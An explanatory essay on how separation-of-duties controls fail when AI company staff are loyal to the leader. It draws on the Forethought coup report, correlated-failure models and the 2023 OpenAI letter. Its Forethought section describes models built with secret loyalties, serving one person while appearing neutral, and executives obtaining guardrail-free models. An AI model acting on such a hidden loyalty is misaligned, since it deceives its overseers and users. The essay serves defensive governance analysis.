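# Separation of duties when staff are loyal to the company's leader

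## What separation of duties assumes about people

Separation of duties is a rule that requires at least two people to take part in a sensitive task. For example, when a company buys goods, one employee places the order and another releases the money, so nobody can invent a supplier and pay its invoice alone. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, call this the most common example and state the general requirement that, for certain sets of transactions, no single person be able to carry out the whole set. Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016), in *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, give two other names for the rule, the "two-man rule" and the "four-eyes policy", and say its usual purpose is to prevent misuse by a single user.

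The head of a company is seldom a single user in that sense. The staff who hold the separate parts of a task may own shares in the company, agree with her beliefs and feel loyal to her. Split duties that stop a dishonest clerk may not restrain a leader with such staff, and AI companies have made this a pressing concern.

Computer scientists borrowed the principle from commerce and the military. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri trace its first appearance in their field to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder in 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with the observation that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because, Needham reasoned, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the lock.

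Clark and Wilson (1987) then made the principle central to commercial computing. They wanted to protect integrity, meaning that a firm's records stay correct and match the world. A computer can compare an invoice with an order, but it cannot check whether the goods arrived at the warehouse. Clark and Wilson therefore proposed dividing each operation into parts and having a different person perform each one. This works as long as those people report what they see independently. If the clerk who orders the goods and the clerk who receives them agree on a false story, the records will be wrong even though they match each other.

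Later writers included this exception in the definition. In a 1990 passage quoted by Li and colleagues, Ravi Sandhu and Sushil Jajodia wrote that a chain of events affecting a firm's assets must involve different individuals at key points, so that it cannot take effect unless they collude. Auditors also rely on separation of duties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) includes "segregation of duties" in its *Federal Internal Control Standards* for federal agencies, as one of the control activities that managers should design. GAO names fraud and improper payments among the risks that the latest revision should help managers address.

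In an AI company, separation of duties may protect something other than money, such as access to a guardrail-free model, a version of the company's AI model without the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Researchers may need such a version to measure what the model can do. Suppose the company's rules require three people to grant access: a requester states the purpose, a security approver checks it against the rules and consents, and an engineer issues the credentials. A rogue researcher would have to get past two colleagues who have no reason to help. But if the chief executive makes the request, for a purpose that the rules forbid, it goes to an approver and an engineer who work for her and whose shares are worth more if she succeeds.

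### The formal rule

Li and colleagues build a separation-of-duties policy from two ingredients. One is the set of permissions {p1, …, pn} that a sensitive task needs, where a permission is the technical right to perform one step. The other is a number k, larger than 1 and no larger than n. An organization satisfies the policy when no group of fewer than k users together holds every permission in the set. Written out, the condition is that for every choice of k − 1 users u1, …, uk−1:

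perms(u1) ∪ … ∪ perms(uk−1) ⊉ {p1, …, pn}

Any k − 1 people who pool their permissions still lack at least one required permission. Smaller groups need no separate test because they cannot hold more permissions than the larger groups that contain them.

Their worked example is a purchase that requires permissions to order the goods, record the invoice, confirm delivery and authorize payment. One policy requires at least three people for all four steps, and another requires at least two for ordering and authorizing payment. Alice works in the warehouse and finance, so she can confirm delivery and authorize payment. Bob, in accounting and quality control, can record invoices and place orders. Carl, an engineer, can only place orders. The two-person policy holds because none of them can both order and authorize payment. The three-person policy fails because Alice and Bob can complete all four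 steps together.

The same test applies to the guardrail-free model, with three permissions (request, approve, release) and k = 3. If three people hold one permission each, any two of them lack the third permission, so the company passes. If the security approver also has the engineer's credentials, two people together hold all three permissions, and the company fails.

The people can also change while the permissions stay the same. In one version of the company, the approver and the engineer hardly know the chief executive and would lose nothing by refusing her. In another, they are old friends of hers who expect to become rich with the company. Both versions pass the test, because its only inputs are the list of who holds which permission and the number k, and replacing strangers with friends changes neither.

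This is not a defect when the rule is used as intended. The number k sets the minimum size of any group that can complete the task. How hard it is to assemble such a group depends on the people involved, and whoever writes the policy has to judge that separately. Bergé and colleagues call constraints like this "user-independent", meaning that they depend only on how the people at different steps relate to each other (for instance, whether the same person does two steps) and not on who those people are. They report that almost all constraints relevant to access control are user-independent.

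Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2005), in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, pointed out that a rule about the number of participants cannot specify what kind of people they must be, such as physicians or certified accountants. They devised an algebra for policies that combine the two, for example "either one manager or two different clerks". A role in this algebra is a named set of users, so a company could define the set of people who own none of its shares and require one of them at every release. This is only a partial remedy, because share registers make that set easy to draw up but nobody keeps a register of who is loyal to whom.

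### What Forethought recommends

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, applies separation of duties directly to the leaders of AI companies. The report is about the risk that one person or a small group uses very advanced AI to seize control of a state, and it places the leaders of the foremost AI projects among the people most likely to try. Two of the dangers it describes bear on a company's internal controls. An executive might obtain a model without guardrails and use it for planning or hacking, or might have a secret loyalty built into a model, a hidden tendency to serve one person's interests while appearing to serve everyone's.

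They suggest that companies guard against unauthorized access by logging and monitoring all use of guardrail-free models, requiring permission from several parties, or not training such models at all. To guard against secret loyalties, they recommend dividing development among different teams. In their example, one team writes the model spec, which describes how the model should behave, a second writes general code for turning a spec into training data, a third produces the data from the particular spec, and a fourth trains the model. Someone on only one of these teams would find it much harder to insert a loyalty than someone with influence over every stage. They also recommend keeping the work divided among human teams even after AI systems can do all of it.

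They also recommend that several people review all code used in model development, because a sophisticated and well-hidden loyalty may need very specific code, which a reviewer could notice. They ask for security that holds against even the most senior insiders, because senior executives may already have the necessary permissions or may demand them.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that two people could conspire, one writing the code for a secret loyalty and the other approving it. They also accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. They respond in part that a measure is harder to remove when it is well established and cheap to operate, and that other powerful people may resist its removal. They add that many would-be usurpers might be opportunists who would act only if they happened to have the means, in which case even a removable obstacle could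 prevent most attempts.

The point about opportunists matters because it does not depend on anyone refusing. A chief executive who must state a purpose and ask two colleagues has to turn a passing temptation into a plan, and some would stop there. But this is a conjecture about character, and Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how common power-seeking leaders are or how many of them would be opportunists. If a leader has already made up her mind, separation of duties stops her only if the staff who operate it are willing to refuse.

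### Three ways the split can fail

Suppose the chief executive gets the guardrail-free model for a forbidden purpose. One possible explanation, which has nothing to do with loyalty, is that somebody held two roles. The engineer stood in for the security approver one summer and kept the approver's rights afterwards. Li and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which Bob orders goods, loses the permission to order, receives the permission to pay, and then pays for his own order, without ever holding both permissions at once. A company can close this gap by recording who performed each step of a task. Ferraiolo and Kuhn call this dynamic separation, and it allows a person to hold both roles but not to authorize a payment that he or she initiated. It is also easy, in ordinary cases, to find people who hold conflicting permissions at the same time. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri prove that checking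 a large system against arbitrary policies is computationally intractable, but when the policy only requires that no one person can complete a task alone (k = 2), a program can check the users one at a time.

A leader can also force a step through. If the approver refuses or is never asked, a chief executive with an administrator's account can bypass him. This danger is behind the demand for security against senior executives, and the direct remedy is to take such accounts away from them. But a chief executive who lacks the technical rights or skill must tell somebody else to switch off the control, and that person can refuse. If he complies, the failure is the administrator's rather than the approver's.

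In the remaining case everybody went along, meaning that they approved or carried out an improper order (one that the company's rules, its stated mission or the law forbids) out of loyalty, interest, fear or mistaken trust. The approver gave approval and the engineer made the release, each using their own credentials, so the logs show three people and three permissions, as the policy requires. They may have done this without agreeing to conspire. The approver may have trusted the chief executive because she had been right before, and the engineer may have seen the approval and assumed that someone had checked. The order may also have looked legitimate. Davidson and colleagues note that executives could demand exclusive access to the best AI systems on grounds of security or productivity, and an employee who hears such a reason may feel that he is doing his job.

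Whether an approver was forced or went along depends on whether he used his permission himself. An approver who consents under threat of dismissal has gone along out of fear. If the leader dismisses him and appoints someone more willing, the leader has forced out one approver and relies on the next to go along. Better tracking of roles and permissions does very little to stop a willing approver, and a loyal staff is likely to include many.

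### The argument against relying on more approvers

These considerations lead to an argument in four steps:

1. Split duties protect against a leader only if someone who holds a part would refuse the improper order or report it.
2. The staff of a company share causes, such as equity, information, beliefs and trust in the same person, that move their decisions together.
3. Those causes favour the leader even when the order is improper.
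4. Therefore adding more staff approvers adds little protection.

The opening premise is almost self-evident for a determined leader. Davidson and colleagues rely on the same idea when they describe government employees as a check on a head of state, because employees can refuse orders they consider illegitimate or blow the whistle on them. They argue that this check would disappear if loyal AI systems took over the employees' work. The premise needs a qualification for an opportunistic leader, because merely having to ask may deter them.

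The second and third premises are distinct, and the conclusion needs both. If staff all tended to refuse together because they took the company's rules seriously, one approver would protect the company about as well as ten. If they instead leaned towards the leader, but each for unrelated private reasons, every additional approver would add another chance of refusal, and a long enough chain would stop almost any order. More approvers stop helping only where one common cause inclines all of them to say yes on the same occasion. How little they then add depends on the strength of that cause, which is a question of probabilities.

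The third premise is the most open to dispute. Colleagues can also share a professional code, a belief in the company's mission or a fear of prosecution, all of which work against an improper order. Staff loyal to a founder may go along with a risky product launch but refuse orders that fall well short of a crime. Much probably depends on how plainly improper the order looks to the approver, and the only way to find out how far loyalty extends is to look at how people in such positions have behaved.

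The conclusion also applies only to staff. The second premise largely doesn't apply to an outside auditor who owns no shares in the company and doesn't owe their career to the leader. None of the four steps makes split duties less effective against a lone thief, whose colleagues have no common reason to help him.

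## How shared motives change the odds

Two approvers are independent if knowing what one did doesn't help predict what the other will do. If A is the event that the first approver goes along with an improper order, and B is the event that the second does, independence means that P(B given A) = P(B), or equivalently that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Their decisions are positively correlated when P(A and B) is larger than that product, so each approver is more likely to go along if the other does. It is enough that both own shares that the order would make more valuable, even if they have never talked.

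The chance that every approver in a chain will go along equals the product of their separate chances only if they decide independently. When they don't, multiplying can make a long chain look much safer than it is.

### Five approvers

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any company. Suppose five people must approve the release of a model without guardrails, and each would go along with an improper order from the chief executive 20% of the time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five go along is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100. A sixth such approver lowers it to about 1 in 15,600.

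Now add a common cause. On one occasion in ten, something brings all five over to the leader's side at once. Perhaps a rival is about to overtake the company and everybody believes that this order will save it. On the other nine occasions the approvers decide independently, and each goes along with probability 1/9. The average for a single approver is the same as before:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2

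Anybody who studied the approvers one at a time would find no difference between the two companies. The chance that all five go along, however, is now

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.10002

which is about 10%, more than 300 times the figure for independent approvers. A sixth approver lowers it from 10.0015% to 10.0002%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the occasions when everybody sides with the leader, and on those occasions the sixth approver sides with her too.

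Before anyone has signed, the second approver has a 20% chance of going along. Once the first approver has signed, that chance rises to 56%, because the first signature is evidence that this is one of the bad occasions. Once four have signed, the fifth has a 99.9% chance of going along.

The first few approvers are still worth having. Going from one approver to two cuts the leader's chance from 20% to 11%, and a third brings it to 10.1%. Adding more people after that gains almost nothing, because the chance can't fall below 10% unless the company makes the common cause rarer or finds an approver whom the cause doesn't affect.

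### When fewer helpers will do

All of this assumes that the leader needs everyone's help. If five engineers each hold credentials that can release the model alone, she needs only one of them, and correlation lowers her chance of finding a willing helper. That chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, if the engineers are independent, and 1 − 0.9 × (8/9)⁵, or about 50%, with the common cause.

In both companies, an average of one person in five is willing to help on each occasion. In the company with independent staff, the willing people are spread over many occasions, so the leader can often find one. In the other company, half of all instances of willingness occur on the one occasion in ten when all five people are willing, and if the leader needs only one helper, she has no use for the other four. The table shows her chance of success for each number of helpers she might need.

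| Helpers needed, out of five | Independent staff | Staff with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 67% | 50% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 19% |
| At least 3 | 5.8% | 11% |
| At least 4 | 0.67% | 10.1% |
| All 5 | 0.032% | 10.0% |

With these numbers, correlation helps the leader only when the leader needs at least three of the five people to help. It weakens rules that require unanimity the most, though these also look the safest in theory.

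### When the leader picks the approvers

Companies usually give each role to several people so that work can continue when someone is ill or asleep. A rule may then require one approver and one engineer when five people are qualified for each role. If the rota names the approver and the engineer, the leader needs both of them to be willing, and her chance is 4% with independent staff and 11% with the common cause. If she can ask anyone qualified, and nobody reports her for asking, she needs only one willing person in each role, and her chance rises to 45% with independent staff and 28% with the common cause. In this example, being able to choose whom to ask helps her more than the correlation does.

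A leader who chooses the approvers can defeat the rule even when nobody's motives change from one occasion to the next. Suppose 100 staff are eligible to approve. Ten are loyalists who would approve anything, and the other 90 would always refuse an improper order. If the company draws two approvers at random, the chance that both are loyalists is 10/100 × 9/99, or about 0.9%. If the leader chooses the pair, she can pick two loyalists every time. Requiring five approvers cuts the chance of randomly drawing an all-loyalist panel to about 1 in 300,000, but a leader who chooses the panel can still fill it with loyalists, as she can with any panel of up to ten.

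The leader has to know who the loyalists are, but her knowledge can be imperfect. If each person she picks has a 70% chance of being a loyalist, she gets a willing pair about half the time. A leader who also hires and promotes can change the pool itself. Tripling the number of loyalists among the 100 people from 10 to 30 raises the chance that a random pair is all loyalist nearly tenfold, to 8.8%.

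A leader can also choose who handles her request, less obviously, by choosing when to make it. If the company draws a new random pair every working day and posts the names in the morning, an all-loyalist pair comes up about once in 110 working days. A leader who can wait therefore has about a 90% chance of seeing one within a year of 250 working days. The draw protects the company only if it takes place after she makes her request and she can't withdraw the request and try again.

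### Whether anybody reports

A leader who gets past the approvers may still fail if somebody who knows about the order reports it. The company needs only one person willing to report, so correlation among the staff hurts it for the same reason it hurt the leader when she needed one helper out of five.

Suppose 200 people know about an improper order, and each would report it with probability 0.02. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The common belief that a large group cannot keep a secret rests on this arithmetic. Now suppose that half the time nobody would report, because everyone trusts the leader's explanation or fears the same retaliation, and the other half of the time each person would report with probability 0.04. The average probability is still 0.02, and the expected number of reports per order is still four. But now there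 are about eight reports half the time and none the other half, so the chance of at least one is about 50%. If 400 people know, the chance rises to 99.97% in the independent case but stays at about 50% in the correlated one.

Approval and reporting are supposed to back each other up. If everyone decides independently, the chance that all five approvers go along and all 200 witnesses keep silent is about 1 in 178,000. If one common cause influences the approvers and a separate, unrelated one influences the witnesses, the chance rises to about 1 in 20. If the same mood influences both groups, it is 1 in 10, and reporting adds practically no protection beyond approval.

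### How engineers handle common causes

Reactor engineers faced this problem decades ago. A plant may have several emergency pumps where one would do, but a single faulty maintenance procedure can disable them all, so multiplying their individual failure probabilities understates the risk of losing every pump. Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974) proposed a simple correction, now known as the beta-factor model. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 handbook, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, describes it as the first model applied to such failures in practice.

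The model has two parameters. Q is the total probability that a component fails, and β is the fraction of that probability which comes from causes shared with the other components in its group. Whenever a shared cause strikes, every component in the group fails. For a group of m components this gives:

- probability that a particular component fails on its own: (1 − β)Q
- probability that a shared cause makes all m fail together: βQ
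- probability that a shared cause makes some but not all of them fail: 0

The chance of losing every component to a shared cause is βQ, which does not depend on the number of components, m. A plant with ten pumps is as likely to lose all of them to a shared cause as a plant with two. The five approvers can be described by the same beta-factor model, with Q = 0.2 and β = 0.5, since half of each approver's willingness comes from the common cause. Multiplying the two gives the 10% floor.

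The handbook acknowledges that the model goes too far in assuming a shared cause always disables every component. In plant records, some redundant components survive. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission still found the model reasonably accurate in some cases for groups of up to three or four components, but generally too pessimistic for larger groups. The same caution applies to a long chain of approvers, because someone may refuse even when shared loyalty favors approval.

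A more flexible version, the binomial failure rate model, adds shocks that give each component only a certain chance of failing. Suppose the common cause still occurs on one occasion in ten but raises each approver's chance of going along to 80% instead of 100%, and the chance on other occasions is 2/15, which keeps the average at 20%. All five then go along 3.3% of the time, a third of the earlier figure but still about 100 times what independence would give. The risk no longer has a floor, so adding approvers keeps reducing it, but slowly. Each one removes about a fifth of the remaining risk, whereas an independent approver would remove four fifths. It would take 26 such approvers to give the protection of five independent ones.

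The claim that more staff approvers add little depends on how complete the leader's hold over them is on a bad occasion. The history of the binomial model is a reason not to assume that this hold is never complete. The original version had only partial shocks and tended to underestimate how often large groups of components fail together, so analysts added a second type of shock that disables every component.

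The handbook lets analysts discard a scenario in which the same maintenance error disables several components if different people serviced them, because people differ in fatigue, ability and how they read a procedure. This reasoning, which also underlies separation of duties, is sensible for accidental errors but doesn't apply to a motive that all those people share.

### Twenty-seven programs

Even people who work separately and have no stake in the result can fail together. The evidence comes from software, where engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority's output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written independently also fail independently.

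Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and answered their questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. After each program had passed its own set of 200 randomly generated test cases, they ran all 27 on one million more and compared the output with that of a separate program that had already passed several million tests.

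Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such cases, a tenth as many, if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed turned up at both universities, so the faults did not come from a shared classroom. They also found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain them. Several programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people make mistakes in the same places.

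Knight and Leveson limited their result to one small program and wrote that it does not make the method useless, only less reliable than the theory predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they answered that critics had misdescribed what they did. The experiment has limited relevance to a company's approvers because it concerned honest mistakes and did not test the effect of loyalty. But it does show that keeping people apart is not enough to make their failures independent. Two conscientious approvers who read the same plausible justification for an improper order may miss the same flaw in it.

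### Committees that vote

A company could also let its approvers vote instead of requiring all of them to agree. The classic argument for large committees is Condorcet's jury theorem. If members decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of an odd-numbered committee is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the committee grows.

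*The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) drops the assumption of independence and shows that a majority's reliability still approaches certainty as the group grows, provided the average correlation between members is small enough. The five approvers do not meet that condition, because on one occasion in ten the whole committee votes with the leader, however many members it has. Each approver refuses an improper order 80% of the time. A majority of the five refuses 94% of the time if they are independent and 89% of the time with the common cause. Enlarging the committee takes the independent figure towards 100% but can never take the correlated figure past 90%.

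Kaniovski (2008) proved that adding members to a jury whose votes are positively correlated can lower its reliability until the jury reaches a certain size, after which further members help again. A rule of unanimous consent avoids this problem because, if the existing approvers behave as before, requiring one more signature can never make approval easier to get.

### What the model shows without measurements

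Nobody has measured these probabilities for the staff of an AI company. The 20%, the one occasion in ten and the 10 loyalists are all invented, so it is fair to question what the arithmetic can prove.

A calculation of how shared motives change the odds cannot prove that any company is in danger. Even reactor analysts, who have records of real failures, find that the share of failures affecting several components at once varies a great deal from case to case. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that for one class of motor-driven pump failures, about 1.1% of events disable two pumps together, but about 3.5% do when the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris. They recommend separate estimates for pumps, valves and other types of component. Figures from power plants therefore can't be used to estimate how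 often a company's approvers will fail together.

Even if a researcher measured each approver separately and found that each goes along exactly 20% of the time, the chance that all five go along could be anywhere from zero to 20%. It is zero if they take turns, with exactly one going along on each occasion, and 20% if all five always decide alike. Data about individuals, however good, cannot determine the chance that all five go along, and there is no particular reason to multiply the five probabilities and use 0.2⁵ as the default.

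Anyone who multiplies average rates while ignoring an influence that sways all the staff alike will overestimate both the chance that some approver refuses and the chance that some witness reports. Let q be the chance that an approver goes along on a given occasion, and let q vary with that influence. If n approvers share the same q and otherwise decide independently, the chance that they all go along is the average of qⁿ. For two or more approvers, this is larger than the nth power of the average of q, unless q never varies. The same reasoning applies to silence among potential witnesses.

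The figure of 1 in 3,100 is roughly right only if occasions on which the whole panel would side with the leader are rarer than that. Establishing this with 95% confidence from observation alone would require about 9,400 improper orders, with no case in which all five approvers went along. Butler and Finelli made a similar point about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that at very high levels of reliability, no feasible experiment can establish that the versions fail independently, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. A company that relies on a long chain of approvers is likewise assuming that they fail independently.

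The common cause in the model could also work against the leader. Suppose the staff share a strong commitment to the rules. Half the time that commitment is fully engaged and everybody refuses. The other half, each approver goes along with probability 0.4, so the average is again 20%. All five go along 0.5% of the time, and a sixth approver cuts that to 0.2%. These approvers are correlated too, but each additional one removes 60% of the remaining risk because there is no occasion on which all of them are sure to say yes. The most important number is therefore how often nearly the whole staff would side with the leader on an improper order. This can be observed only when many employees have to choose at the same time, not by asking them one by one whether they would refuse.

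## The OpenAI employee letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday night almost every employee had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and by Wednesday he had won his job back. The episode supports the third premise of the argument against relying on more approvers, that the causes staff share favour the leader even when the order is improper, less directly than it seems to. Altman had not ordered the signers to do anything improper, and they had several different reasons for siding with him.

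### Five days

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company in which investors could hold equity, but left control with the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees had to accept that the founding charter "always comes first", as Fortune (2023) reported. The board did not need any employee's consent to dismiss the chief executive, so on paper staff loyalty could not weaken its check on him.

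The directors' brief public explanation for dismissing Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, which hindered their ability to do their job. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another of its founders, from the board, and he quit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* names the four remaining directors: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

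According to press reports collected in a Fortune timeline (2023), Altman and Brockman spent Friday night planning a new company and discussing which former colleagues to bring along. Investors considered joining with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, to threaten lawsuits and withhold computing power. On Sunday Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch (South China Morning Post, *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*).

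Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research unit. He testified in 2026 that he had wanted to stop them from founding a competitor, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Field and Lopatto, 2026). The staff letter became public after the hiring was announced, so its signers could already move to Microsoft together. Time stamps in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* (2023) show that its brief on the hiring appeared at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday and its brief on the letter at 6:49 a.m.

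Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reproduces the letter's main demands. The signers wanted every director to resign, the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman to return. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them that there were jobs for all. They added that they would take this step "imminently".

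Sutskever also signed, though he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. On Monday he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. That left three directors holding out. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* cites a person with knowledge of the talks who said the three were ready to find out whether the staff would really quit.

The directors never ran that test. On 22 November Nadella welcomed "the changes to the OpenAI board" and said that he, Altman and Brockman had been talking. McCauley and one other independent director resigned, and Bret Taylor, whom the signers had proposed as a director, became chair. McCauley later told the court that the board reversed course after staff began to side with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the old arrangement, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

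### Counting the signatures

News reports give at least seven different totals for the letter, mostly because people kept signing all day. The journalist Kara Swisher put the number at 505 on Monday morning. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported nearly 600. The Decoder (2023) first gave about 650, citing a post by the OpenAI employee Lilian Weng, and then 730, citing another employee, Will Depue. Engadget revised its figure from about 500 to more than 700 at 2:33 p.m. Eastern time, less than five hours after The Information's first brief.

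Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that more than 95% of employees had signed by mid-afternoon, which would be at least 732 of 770. The highest figure, 747 of 770 (97%) by the end of Monday, comes from a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

Timing explains only some of the differences. Swisher divided her count of 505 by a staff of 700, which gives 72%, whereas most outlets put the staff at about 770, which would give 66%. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725" on Tuesday, which is consistent with the higher totals. The figures also came from different people, some of them employees with an interest in a large number. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter and confirmed that the signatures amounted to a majority of the staff, but could not independently verify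 that every signature belonged to an employee, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted. The figure of 747 comes from unnamed people with direct knowledge.

Even the lowest figure is a clear majority, and nothing suggests that a large group of employees openly took the board's side. The order in which people signed matters more than the exact count. If Swisher's 505 and the final 747 are both right, 242 people, almost a third of the signers, added their names after about two thirds of the staff had already signed. Because they did not decide in isolation, the 747 signatures are weaker evidence of what employees thought than 747 separate, private answers would be.

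### The money at stake

When the board acted, OpenAI's employees were about to get a chance to sell shares through a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors buy shares from a private company's staff. The venture firm Thrive Capital and possibly others were to buy at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported on the Monday that the offer was due to end at the beginning of December and that the buyers had not yet wired any money. It called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The South China Morning Post's source was a little more hopeful, saying that Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that it could lure him back.

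The price had risen steeply since April, when an earlier tender offer valued the company at $29 billion (Mathews, 2023, *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*). If share values rose in step with the company's valuation, an employee whose shares were worth $1 million in April could have expected nearly $3 million in November. Sellers in private deals had even been asking for prices that implied a valuation of more than $100 billion, the South China Morning Post reported, but that market dried up on the day of the firing. Some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board.

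Evidence of what this meant for individuals comes mainly from a Business Insider report of December 2023, which two other outlets summarized. According to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, base salaries typically started at $300,000 and a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years. Microsoft had agreed only verbally to match the staff's pay, and one employee doubted that it would compensate anybody for lost equity. Another explained the motive by saying that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake, a remark repeated in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023).

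The tender offer also makes the threat to resign harder to believe, because moving to Microsoft would have destroyed it just as surely as Altman's absence. A former employee described the threat as a bluff that worked. DailyAI adds that insiders said staff were prepared to leave, though for other AI start-ups and not for Microsoft. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and an investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. Still, employees risked very little by signing the letter, and they did not go on to resign, which could have lost them a great deal.

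Accounts from a few anonymous employees show that a person could think Altman was a poor manager and still sign the letter because his return protected the value of the shares. These accounts cannot establish how many of the 747 signed for money. Nearly everyone on the staff had that financial interest at the same time, which makes it a common cause in the sense used in the earlier calculations.

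### What the staff knew, and who was asking them to sign

The board had much more material against Altman than it published. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation, describes memos that Sutskever compiled in the autumn of 2023, with roughly seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary. Sutskever alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and had deceived them about internal safety protocols. He sent the memos to fellow directors as disappearing messages, so ordinary employees could not read them.

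The staff heard a different account from their managers. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told them in a memo that the dismissal followed a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Shear, whom the board had just appointed, also denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the cause. In their letter, quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the signers complained that the executives had asked many times for specific facts and that the board had "never provided any written evidence".

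McCauley testified that, in the meantime, she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup," according to Piedmont Exedra. Her account of the calls is second-hand, but *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, also concludes that the directors failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. Whatever was said in the calls, staff could talk to Altman's supporters all weekend but heard very little from the board.

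Sohail, citing Business Insider's interviews, reports that some employees felt pressured to sign the letter. People familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that staff had also pressured Sutskever over the weekend to change his position. He knew more about Altman's conduct than any other board member, so a lack of information cannot explain why he signed.

The letter's visible list of signatures would have added to the pressure to sign even if nobody had urged anyone to. Employees who hesitated could see the names of senior managers, including Murati, Lightcap and the co-founder John Schulman. As the list grew, an absent name also became easier to notice. An employee who had not signed on Monday morning was one of hundreds, but by the evening only 23 had not signed, and Altman looked increasingly likely to return as chief executive. Those 23 did not necessarily all oppose him.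 Some may have been ill or travelling, or may have disliked open letters.

### What signers said under oath

In 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued the company and its leaders, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and several people who had signed the letter had to explain why they had signed it.

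In recorded testimony, Murati severely criticized Altman. She said he told one person one thing and another the opposite, pitted executives against each other and was at times deceptive. Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they had removed him. CNA's *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* gives her reason: "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart." She particularly feared that researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or Musk's company, xAI. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* reports that rallying employees around two large partners, Microsoft and Salesforce, was a key part of her plan to hold the company together.

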